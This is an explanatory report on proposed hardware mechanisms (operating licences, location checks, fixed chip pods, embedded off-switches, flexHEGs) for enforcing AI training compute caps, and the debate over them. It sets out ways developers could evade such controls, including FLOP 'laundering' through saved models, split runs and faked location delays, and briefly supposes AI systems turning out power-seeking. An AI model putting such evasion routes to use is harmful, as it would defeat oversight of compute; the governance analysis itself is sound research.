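# Hardware-enabled mechanisms as a way to enforce AI compute limits

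## How AI chips could be licensed, located and limited

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security features in or attached to AI chips that report, restrict or stop the chips' use. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Most proposals start from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. A more ambitious use would be to enforce a limit on the computation used to train any one AI model. Some of the underlying technology already ships in commercial chips, and engineers have prototyped a little more, but most complete designs exist only on paper.

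### Why chips are a point of control

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A training cap limits the total FLOP that may go into one model. Governments have so far used such totals mainly to decide who must report. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report any system they trained with more than 10^26 operations.

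A limit on how much computation each chip can do does not cap a training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each do 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Together they reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, with each chip contributing 10^21 FLOP. If a rule stopped every chip at 10^21 FLOP, the developer could bring in more chips and continue training the same model. To enforce a training cap, somebody has to know which chips worked on the same model and for how long.

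Chips are nevertheless easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts data and algorithms, which people can copy and send around the world, with chips, which are physical objects that a seller can withhold. When the paper was written, the few companies at the frontier of AI typically trained their models on very large numbers of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s, and the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Yet high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them could leave most of the electronics industry unaffected.

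Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia leads in design, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential manufacturing machines. Taiwan's TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three companies that produce the memory in most leading AI chips at a globally competitive scale. A handful of allied governments could therefore get a feature into nearly every advanced chip. However, chip design is becoming less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have chip projects, and a mechanism that fits only Nvidia's products would not cover theirs.

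### Security features already on chips

Much of what a hardware-enabled mechanism needs is ordinary security technology. The basic tool is a pair of cryptographic keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

Manufacturers use this to protect firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. They sign each version, and the chip checks the signature when it starts up and loads only code that passes. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with known flaws. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have both features, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) records. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

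In attestation, a chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, software or activity, which an outsider can then check. The statement could include how much computation the chip has done. A meter on the chip would count clock cycles or another measure of work, and the chip would sign the total.

Such a report is reliable only if the chip's operator cannot alter the count before the chip signs it. A trusted execution environment would help, because it is a protected area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. Nvidia put one in the H100 so that customers could process confidential data on machines they do not own.

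Companies have long used these features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on processors its customers already own. These uses mostly guard against outsiders or malicious software. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that a mechanism for governing AI has to assume that the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can open the case and work on the hardware undisturbed. CNAS judged that the protections on the H100 could not withstand such physical access.

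### A module that can block the chip

The main early proposal to build on these features is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They call the general idea "on-chip governance". Their design centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule requires one, a valid operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. In this design, the manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence.

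The firmware check matters as much as the licence because any security system will turn out to have flaws, and owners who want to escape a restriction have an incentive to leave them unpatched. The module would require them to install the update or lose the use of the chip. The updated firmware could then enforce limits on use and produce the signed statements that an outside verifier needs.

In CNAS's scheme, the chip's user makes a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and the trusted execution environment lets another party confirm it without seeing the user's code or data. CNAS did not want secret monitoring or a back door. A regulator could decline to renew the licence for a user who refuses a legally required check or who obtained the chip in breach of export rules.

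The authors expected the technology to arrive in stages:

- In the short term, chip firms would send firmware updates to exported chips with an early version of the operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of smuggling.
- Next, they would make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. That could be enough wherever inspectors can occasionally visit.
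- Later generations of chips would have stronger physical protection, which would make inspections less necessary.

AI chips in 2024 had some but not all components of this architecture, and CNAS saw physical security as the main technical challenge. The scheme would also need institutions to track who owns each chip and, where required, inspect chips for tampering.

The report's first aim was export control. If officials could restrict a smuggled chip after its sale, they would have less need to ban sales to whole countries. The report lists enforcing international agreements on large-scale training among the later applications, and gives the example of developers credibly reporting training runs above a computation threshold. Credible reporting would help to police a training cap, but it would not make chips stop when a model reached the limit.

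### Licences that run out and pods that cannot grow

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for technical ideas for limiting the training of large AI models, and raised the prospect of exempting chips that used them from its export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, develops two designs for this purpose, offline licensing and the fixed set. It appeared ten days after the CNAS report. A later paper by O'Gara and colleagues, with Kulp as one of the lead authors, sets out how both designs would work.

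Offline licensing treats computation like prepaid credit. It has three parts: a licence, a meter and a throttle.

1. A licence provider, such as a regulator, signs a digital licence for a set amount of work and sends it to the chip's operator.
2. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which sits in memory that nobody can rewrite.
3. The chip runs normally while the meter counts down the allowance.
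4. When the allowance reaches zero, the throttle shuts the chip down or holds it to a reduced capacity until a new licence arrives.

The chip needs no live connection to the provider while it works, which suits data centres that keep their machines offline for security. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, worked out defences against the obvious ways to cheat. The signature prevents forgery, a serial number that rises with each licence lets the chip reject old ones, and a device number ties each licence to one chip so that an operator cannot copy it to others.

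A licensing scheme could meter chip use in several ways. RAND's candidates include arithmetic operations, energy, elapsed time and traffic to memory, many of which modern chips already track. Petrie favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are easy to count, hard to falsify and roughly proportional to the operations in a training run. The scheme's designers would also have to choose how much use each licence allows. Smaller licences give the provider more frequent chances to refuse a new one, but they also mean more paperwork and a greater risk of interruption for the operator.

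At the rate in the example above, 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 69 million hours. A provider that issued every licence would know how many chip-hours it had granted to each company, but not how the company had divided them between one large model and several small ones, or between training models and running them for customers. To be certain by licensing alone that a company stayed under a training cap, the provider would have to keep the company's entire allowance below the cap, which would restrict a great deal of harmless work.

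RAND's other design, the fixed set, limits how many chips can work together. Chips that share a large training run must constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. In a fixed set, the chips come assembled in a pod, and each is authorised to connect at high speed only to the others in its pod, while links to the outside are slow. A protected component called a root of trust authenticates the connections, and chips disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an additional chip. The owner can still run existing models and train small ones, but has trouble joining several pods into a cluster for frontier training.

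A pod limits the speed of a training run, so it caps total compute only over a given period. At the rate used above, a pod of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is effectively a ban on runs of that size. A pod of 8,000 chips would take about a year. As chips become faster, the permitted pod size must shrink to keep the same limit.

The design is difficult to use in practice because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must regularly swap them, and a pod that accepts replacements needs some secure way to tell a replacement from an addition. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible variant in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with a limited number of others. A regulator can raise or lower that limit. One way to enforce it is to encrypt all traffic between chips and ration the keys. The H100 already has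 encryption hardware for its connection to the host computer, though the faster links between chips would probably need their own. Both versions also work only if training continues to need fast links. Developers are working on methods that spread a training run across distant sites with much less traffic, and O'Gara and colleagues expect progress there to weaken limits on clusters more than it weakens licensing.

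Neither of RAND's designs exists as a finished product for AI chips. Licensing is closer to being one, because Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons.

### Checking where a chip is

To withhold a licence from a smuggled chip, a regulator must first know that it was smuggled. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne address this problem in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They reject satellite positioning as the main method, partly because the signal may not reach chips inside a data centre and partly because researchers had shown that about $200 of equipment can fake it.

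Their alternative uses the time that a message takes to travel. A server in a known place, which they call a landmark, exchanges a cryptographic challenge with the chip. The chip's reply depends on a secret key that only it holds, so the landmark knows which chip is answering, and the delay shows how far away the chip could possibly be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D in kilometres is

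D = 200 × T

The paper illustrates this with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A message between Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. A chip with that delay can be at most 933 kilometres from the landmark, which makes China implausible. North Korea is partly within that range, but the paper discounts it because its connections to the wider internet are so poor. From Shanghai the message takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. That leaves China possible without proving that the chip is there, so a regulator would have grounds to investigate.

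The method works best for checking whether a chip is outside a forbidden area. An owner who delays the chip's replies makes it look farther away, which attracts suspicion. Speeding them up is a bigger worry. Internet traffic normally takes indirect and congested routes, so a smuggler who leases a private fibre line could make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Regulators could guard against still faster routes, such as radio or satellite links, by calculating distances with the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. But the circles would be 50% wider, and in trials with real landmarks this stricter test seemed likely to leave the locations of many compliant chips, perhaps more than half, unproven.

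Location verification also depends on the chip's key staying secret. An owner who extracted the key could load it onto a different device in a permitted country and have that device answer the location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their proof of concept recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

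IAPS estimated that the location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It would need several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with the total. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers costing roughly $25,000 each annually. Both estimates are small compared with the price of a large AI data centre.

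Location checks are further along than the other designs. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the technology, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips, and Nvidia has called software of this kind "technically feasible to develop". Location checks are also the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. They could help enforce a training cap only indirectly. They don't measure computation, but they could reveal a large group of chips in one region, which might suggest a training run.

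### Off-switches spread across the chip

If a chip's security depends on a single module, an attacker only has to defeat that module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small, independent security blocks among the circuits that do the chip's work. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data, and would halt it unless the chip had recent authorisation. Disabling a few blocks would gain an attacker nothing, because the rest would still make the chip's results useless.

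Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that approves use, which signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation until it needs a new licence. An old licence does not work because the number is new each time. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10^25.

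The switch turns the chip off by default, so the chip stops by itself unless its permission is regularly renewed. This avoids relying on a shutdown command, which nobody can reliably send to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The blocks store no secrets, only the authoriser's public key, which is wired permanently into the circuit and cannot be used to sign licences. The private key is the greater danger, since a thief could use it to license any chip that relied on it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the private key, which would also suit an agreement between countries that do not trust one another.

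The blocks would take up little room on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Their share of the chip's area would only roughly match that figure, which also leaves out the extra circuitry to carry numbers and licences to and from the blocks. Even a total several times larger would be a modest share of the chip.

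Petrie's design is still a proposal. Chip designers would have to build its blocks into new chips and could not add them to chips already in use. For existing chips, Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch, which would be much quicker to deploy but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat. Either switch can count a chip's operations and cut them off, but it cannot identify which model the operations are for. The flexHEG, the rule-checking processor described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), would have to supply that information.

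## The case for enforcing a training cap on the chip

Licences, location checks and limits on cluster size do not show which model a computation belongs to. The proposed flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is meant to do so. Each AI chip would sit beside a rule-checking processor, inside a casing that protects both from tampering, and the processors on different chips would combine their records. A training cap is one of the most basic rules such a system could enforce.

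### Why rivals would need a device they both trust

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that governments will not place serious limits on their own AI developers without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same. Inspections could provide that assurance, but an inspector who checked a training run properly would see the code, data and methods behind it. Each side wants to keep those from the other, and revealing them could speed up the rival's programme. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side had complied would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with so much access.

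Proponents propose using the chip in place of an inspector. A processor beside the chip would check its work locally and sign a short statement, for example that a particular model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rival government could verify the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

Computation suits this kind of check because a machine can count it. Petrie and colleagues also consider capability limits, but these would need tests that developers could not train a model to fail on purpose, and nobody has a reliable way to make such tests. But a FLOP count measures only an input. Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that better algorithms would keep making models more capable under the same cap.

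Both sides would also have to trust the device. Its designers would publish the full design so that each government could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if suspicion remained, two rival blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself whenever the processors' outputs differed.

This case assumes that major governments come to see advanced AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely otherwise. They also concede that simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough. The case is therefore strongest when governments are frightened enough to want a limit but too suspicious to let each other's inspectors in.

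### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 design

The original idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It appeared in August 2024 in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, which listed a limit on total training FLOP as the first use. The memo argued for prevention because penalties might come too late if breaking the rules caused a catastrophe. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. With that protection, governments would not need a central chip registry, location tracking or human inspections.

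Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed an architecture for the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They described how processors could pass each other "receipts" for the computation behind each intermediate result, and how a chip could block any step that would take the total computation over a limit.

ARIA then commissioned a fuller study, published in three parts in April 2025. It concluded that much of the original vision was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because many rules are too vague for a chip to check by itself and the tamper protection of a device not yet widely used could not be trusted completely. The study predicted that early flexHEGs would need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a registry of the chips' owners and locations. It also made automatic enforcement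 optional, so that a flexHEG could only produce evidence and leave governments to act on it.

### The processor, the interlock and the encrypted links

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that watches the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. The processor runs general-purpose code, so authorised parties can update the rules. It can also be far simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier for outsiders to audit. It would not have to repeat all the chip's work, because recomputing a random sample of the results could expose false claims. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

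All data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the interlock. This lets the guarantee processor monitor and block that traffic without relying on data the chip reports about its own activity. That matters because AI chip makers keep their designs secret, and a foreign government could not easily audit those designs.

Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising place for an interlock that outside engineers could build. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. Replacing a card would be much faster than redesigning an AI chip. But chips within a server also exchange data over faster direct links that bypass the card, so this version would probably have to treat each server as a single unit.

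Once data leaves the secure enclosure, it travels over cables that the owner controls. The guarantee processors therefore encrypt it:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its approved recipients, either from a stored list or from a governing body that must first give permission.
3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data, and sends that key to the recipients in a form that only they can decrypt.
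4. The recipients load the key and use it to decrypt the data and check that nobody has altered it.

Encrypting the traffic between chips prevents a chip outside the declared group from reading it. If the processors have to get their keys from a governing body, that body also gets to approve each cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's total.

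### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Seen alone, each chip in a large training run is just multiplying matrices. To find the total for the model, the system has to follow the results as they move from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send a record of the computation along with the data:

1. The operator turns each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it back on.
2. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
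3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log. This lists every session that has contributed so far, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. Where a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Adding up the log gives the total computation that could have influenced the data now on the chip. The guarantee processor would enforce a cap by blocking any operation that would push this total over the limit, such as merging the results of several chips.

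The log has to list sources separately because results go back and forth. In the authors' example, one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running total would give 5,000:

| Step | Single running total | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A does 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| Chip B receives the result and does 1,000 FLOP | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
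| Chip A receives B's result | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 (total 3,000) |

Chips in a real run exchange results constantly, so the error would soon be much larger than the true figure. Keeping the higher count for each source avoids this, because a session's count can only rise, so the higher number is always the more recent one.

The log would be fairly small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number, 12 bytes for the count, and one bit for the type of source. A million chips would therefore produce about 28 megabytes, close to the paper's estimate of roughly 30. Twelve bytes are ample for the count, since they can hold a number up to about 8×10^28.

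Whether a 30-megabyte log is a burden depends on how much data the chip sends. The paper compares the log with transfers measured in gigabytes, to which it would add 3% or less. If a chip sent only 10 megabytes, though, the log would be three times the size of the data. For such cases, the paper suggests that intermediate points in the network could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

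Long transfers create another problem, because the chip may do more work after it sends the log but before it sends the last of the data. The interlock could add an allowance to the count in advance and halt the transfer if the chip used up the allowance. It would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because other chips keep the highest count rather than adding the counts together.

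The algorithm assumes that the interlock can measure how much work its own chip has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code it runs, or estimating the work from its power use. Using the counters requires trusting the chip, and power use gives only an approximation, so the total can be no more reliable than these local measurements.

### How a developer could split a run

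The count returns to zero when a chip restarts, so a developer could evade the cap by training a model to just below it, saving the model, restarting the chips and loading the saved model as if it were ordinary outside data. The interlock would then record a new run. Two clusters could also work on one model at the same time and disguise the results they exchanged as training material or user messages. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". A ban on all outside data would not work, because every training run needs some.

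One proposed safeguard is to audit the incoming data. The interlock would record the data's size and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. An auditor would later inspect the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and sign a statement that the data with that fingerprint came from people. A saved model would fail this check. The drawback is less privacy, since someone outside the company would see part of its training data.

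The alternative is to delay outside data. The developer would have to show that the data's fingerprint had existed for a set time, using an auditor's statement or a post on a public blockchain, so nobody would need to read the data itself. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop clusters from working in parallel, because they have to exchange results so often. To stop a developer from continuing to train a saved model, the delay would have to last months. Small amounts of data could enter immediately, provided the interlock logged them to keep the total from becoming large.

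Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a three-month delay between runs. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting plus computing time. They give ten restarts and at least 30 months, which counts one wait too many. If each run took 29 days, as on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the project would last about three years, compared with less than ten months without the cap.

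The delay thus limits how fast a developer can train a model, but a patient developer could still exceed the cap. With 29-day runs and three-month waits, the developer could also keep the cluster busy almost all the time by rotating four models through it.

A developer could also avoid joining the pieces into one model. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a system that sends each input to one or more of several neural networks. If the developer trained each network separately, every run could stay under the cap while the whole system exceeded it, and the chips could not easily detect this. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller networks to limit the system's performance, so a regulator could compensate by setting a lower cap. Regulators could also ask for basic details of all training runs and look for many similar ones.

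### Proving past use and preventing future use

A signed FLOP count can show after the fact that a given model stayed under the cap, but by itself it does not show that the developer trained no other model. To show that, the developer would have to demonstrate that its chips' recorded workloads and idle time add up to the full capacity of the data centre, leaving no room for an undeclared run.

Even complete records cannot stop a developer from breaking a rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification relies on an outside threat, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales, to make developers comply and keep supplying evidence. For example, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that uses trusted execution environments to produce signed records of how a model was trained, but a developer who wanted to break a rule could run the chips without that software.

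Enforcement can guarantee future compliance because the guarantee processor could block the step that would break the cap, even if the owner wanted to proceed. An agreed group of states could set the rule, or owners could adopt it voluntarily for a fixed period during which they could not remove it themselves.

Expiring operating licences can enforce a cap based on a count of the computation performed, without an interlock that blocks individual steps. This works if chips stop running when their licences expire and the regulator renews a licence only after receiving evidence that the chips have stayed within the rules. Each licence could also specify the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, which would force owners to install new rules.

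The length of the licence matters a great deal. The authors mention three months as a possible interval, which is long enough for the 100,000-chip cluster to take a single run to about three times a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

Aarne and Petrie suspect that enforcing rules on the chip could make an agreement weaker than one based only on verification. Suppose one state secretly found a way to disable the rules on its chips. Its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the rivals might need time to remove the restrictions, which would give the cheating state a longer lead. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the breach.

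The paper also includes a simple model of two rival blocs deciding whether to keep such an agreement. In the model, the agreement holds if both sides see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, if breaking the agreement first gives no more than a 75% chance of winning, and if winning is worth around 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. These figures are assumptions, and a government that valued victory much more highly could decide to break the agreement.

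### What engineers have built

The August 2024 memo rated the required technologies between 2 and 6 on a nine-point readiness scale. The goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, with every part at level 7 or above. Level 7 requires a demonstration in real operating conditions. One or more funders were expected to issue calls for proposals soon, but the memo was not such a call.

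When the interim report appeared, engineers were already working on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf parts and open-source designs. It cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could also cite an existing prototype that measured power use at high resolution. Such measurements could help estimate how much computation one chip has done, but they cannot show which chips contributed to the same model, and the algorithm for counting computation across chips had only been sketched.

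Petrie and Aarne proposed spending $10 million to $100 million to produce a working flexHEG for leading AI chips. They estimated that its four main projects, which cover the enclosure, the processor, the records of computation and the automatic checks, would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the results. They thought deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing data centres. Even if work had begun at once, deployment would have started in 2027 at the earliest, the year by which they hoped to see flexHEGs in large new data centres.

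### A global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes the flexHEG in its plan to halt large training runs worldwide, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". Its authors, who first posted the plan in June 2025, are mostly independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

An international body would set a FLOP threshold, certify chips that enforce it and control their firmware updates. The chips would stop a training run that was about to cross the threshold and produce receipts for auditors to check. The plan also calls for a global registry of chips, identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computation, and controls on chip exports and production. The plan presents its technical, tracking and legal measures as a set that fails if one is missing.

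In a September 2025 version of the paper, they acknowledge that flexHEGs are not yet available and will need several years of research. In the nearer term they favour offline licences, which they think manufacturers could add to existing chips through firmware within a year, though they rate this method's resistance to tampering as low. To pause development, the licensing authority would stop renewing the licences, which would halt small training runs as well as very large ones.

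Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that a developer could evade a limit on each chip by splitting a large run into smaller tasks. Their remedies include coordinated checks across data centres, limits on cluster size and central licence servers. The flexHEG log could trace tasks that exchange results over monitored links, but a developer who moved the results around as outside data would recreate the laundering problem.

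The cap would also have to change, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. One proposal is for experts to review the cap regularly, guided by broad tests of what models can do. If a new model matched the previous best with less computation, the body setting the cap could lower it. The proposal doesn't specify which tests to use, and it calls for a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

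## The case for narrower mechanisms and the case against any

Some specialists who see a use for security features on AI chips prefer something much more modest than a flexHEG. Others, including Nvidia, oppose any feature that would let an outsider turn a chip off.

### Starting from the threat

Lennart Heim, who researches the use of computing power in AI policy, argued in 2024 that people should temper their enthusiasm for hardware-enabled mechanisms, partly because no mechanism can distinguish good AI from bad. A chip multiplies matrices, and the arithmetic looks much the same whether the model will help to design medicines or weapons. A chip can at most measure things loosely related to danger, such as the amount of computation or the number of chips working together.

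Heim would therefore choose the mechanism last. Officials would first name a threat, then decide what assurance would address it, and only then look for a mechanism that could provide that assurance. This approach leads to very different answers for different threats:

| Threat | Assurance needed | Possible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler moves chips to a forbidden country | Each chip is still outside that country | Location check or inspection |
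| A thief steals chips from a data centre | The thief cannot use them for long | Expiring operating licence |
| A foreign buyer joins exported chips into a frontier cluster | The chips cannot exchange data quickly outside their pod | Fixed set |
| A rival state secretly trains a model above an agreed cap | No model has exceeded the cap, counting all the chips that worked on it | FlexHEGs on nearly every chip, plus checks on outside data |

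The last row of the table requires nearly everything described in the flexHEG study. A government worried only about smuggling would gain little from such a system but bear all its costs.

Some of the 13 experts at a RAND workshop in April 2024 similarly thought that narrow designs were more feasible and that broad ones carried greater security and misuse risks. RAND published the results in June 2025, but the workshop took place four months before the first flexHEG memo, so the participants were not judging that design.

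The open problems that O'Gara and colleagues list are another reason to start small. They include defending against attackers who may have a state's resources, protecting the privacy of the chips' owners, and handling the variety of chips and networks that developers use. Each is harder to solve for a training cap than for a location check. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, while an audit of outside data could expose part of a company's training set. A location check also deals with one chip at a time, while a cap has to work on whatever network connects the chips.

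Heim's approach works less well for threats officials cannot yet name. Petrie gives the example of a leading lab discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons. A government that had required only location checks would know where the chips were but could not use them to stop the work. Owners keep chips for years, so governments would have to install a stronger mechanism before they knew whether they needed it.

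Operating licences are among the simplest designs, but whoever issues them can stop every chip that depends on them. The objections to off-switches therefore apply to licences as well as to the flexHEG.

### Why an off-switch worries buyers

At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into or control a device. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators said they were protecting Chinese users' data security and cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips. The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, had not moved in Congress since its introduction in May, but it had already given China a reason to question Nvidia's products.

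Nvidia replied within days in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

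Critics object on security grounds that attackers could target any control the authorities can use. The main proposals do not recommend the kind of switch NVIDIA describes, which could disable chips without users' knowledge or consent. CNAS rejected secret monitoring and backdoors, and Petrie's embedded off-switch does not respond to remote shutdown commands, so a hacker could not stop a chip by sending one.

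Expiring licences, however, would let an attacker disable chips by knocking out the licensing service until the chips' licences ran out. Longer licences would give the authorities more time to restore the service, but also give a developer more time to break the rules.

Nvidia's post also lists many uses for its chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. CNAS's proposal covers only high-performance chips in data centres, so it would exclude most of those devices. But hospitals and banks also rent computing power from data centres, and a mistaken shutdown there could affect many customers who don't train AI.

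Foreign buyers have a further reason for concern, because withholding a licence can disable chips they already own, whereas an export ban only stops them from buying more. If a US regulator issued the licences, Washington could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a dispute over trade or anything else. Even a government that trusted the current US administration would have to consider what a later one might do.

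That reach also makes a licence useful for enforcing a cap, so designers cannot remove the problem without weakening the mechanism. If buyers responded by switching to chips without the feature, the cap would cover less of the world's computing power. China may also have had commercial reasons for questioning the H20, since it wants its companies to use Chinese chips. But the episode shows that even a proposal to track chips, without a way to switch them off, can become a reason to distrust them.

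### Sharing control of the rules

In their flexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne try to answer these objections by making the device open to inspection and dividing control over it. Buyers could look for backdoors in the published designs. No single government or company could change the rules, because a change would need signatures from at least k of n parties. Each chip would check the signatures before accepting a change, so an attacker would have to obtain k keys instead of one.

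Choosing k involves a trade-off. Any k parties can make a change, while any n − k + 1 can block one by withholding their signatures. Suppose that ten governments each hold a key:

| Signatures required | Governments needed to make a change | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 9 | 2 |

A high threshold makes it harder for one bloc to impose new rules on everyone else, but it also lets a small group block improvements to the rules. This drawback would be much greater if the same governments also had to approve operating licences. With a threshold of nine, any two governments could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign renewals.

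The threshold also does not ensure that the signatories are independent. If seven of the ten governments were close allies, a requirement for seven signatures would give a country outside the alliance little protection. The parties would therefore have to negotiate who held the keys as carefully as how many signatures were required.

Petrie and Aarne propose two further safeguards. Rule updates would expire, so parties that agreed to a restriction would not be bound by it for ever. There would also be a baseline ruleset that nobody could revoke, so owners could still use their chips under it even if the key-holders fell out or tried to use new rules against them.

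The paper acknowledges that if the baseline contained a flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation. An owner who wanted to escape the rules would have good reason to refuse. CNAS instead proposed that chips stop working unless their owners installed required firmware. That approach gets flaws fixed, but it gives whoever signs the firmware the power that foreign buyers fear.

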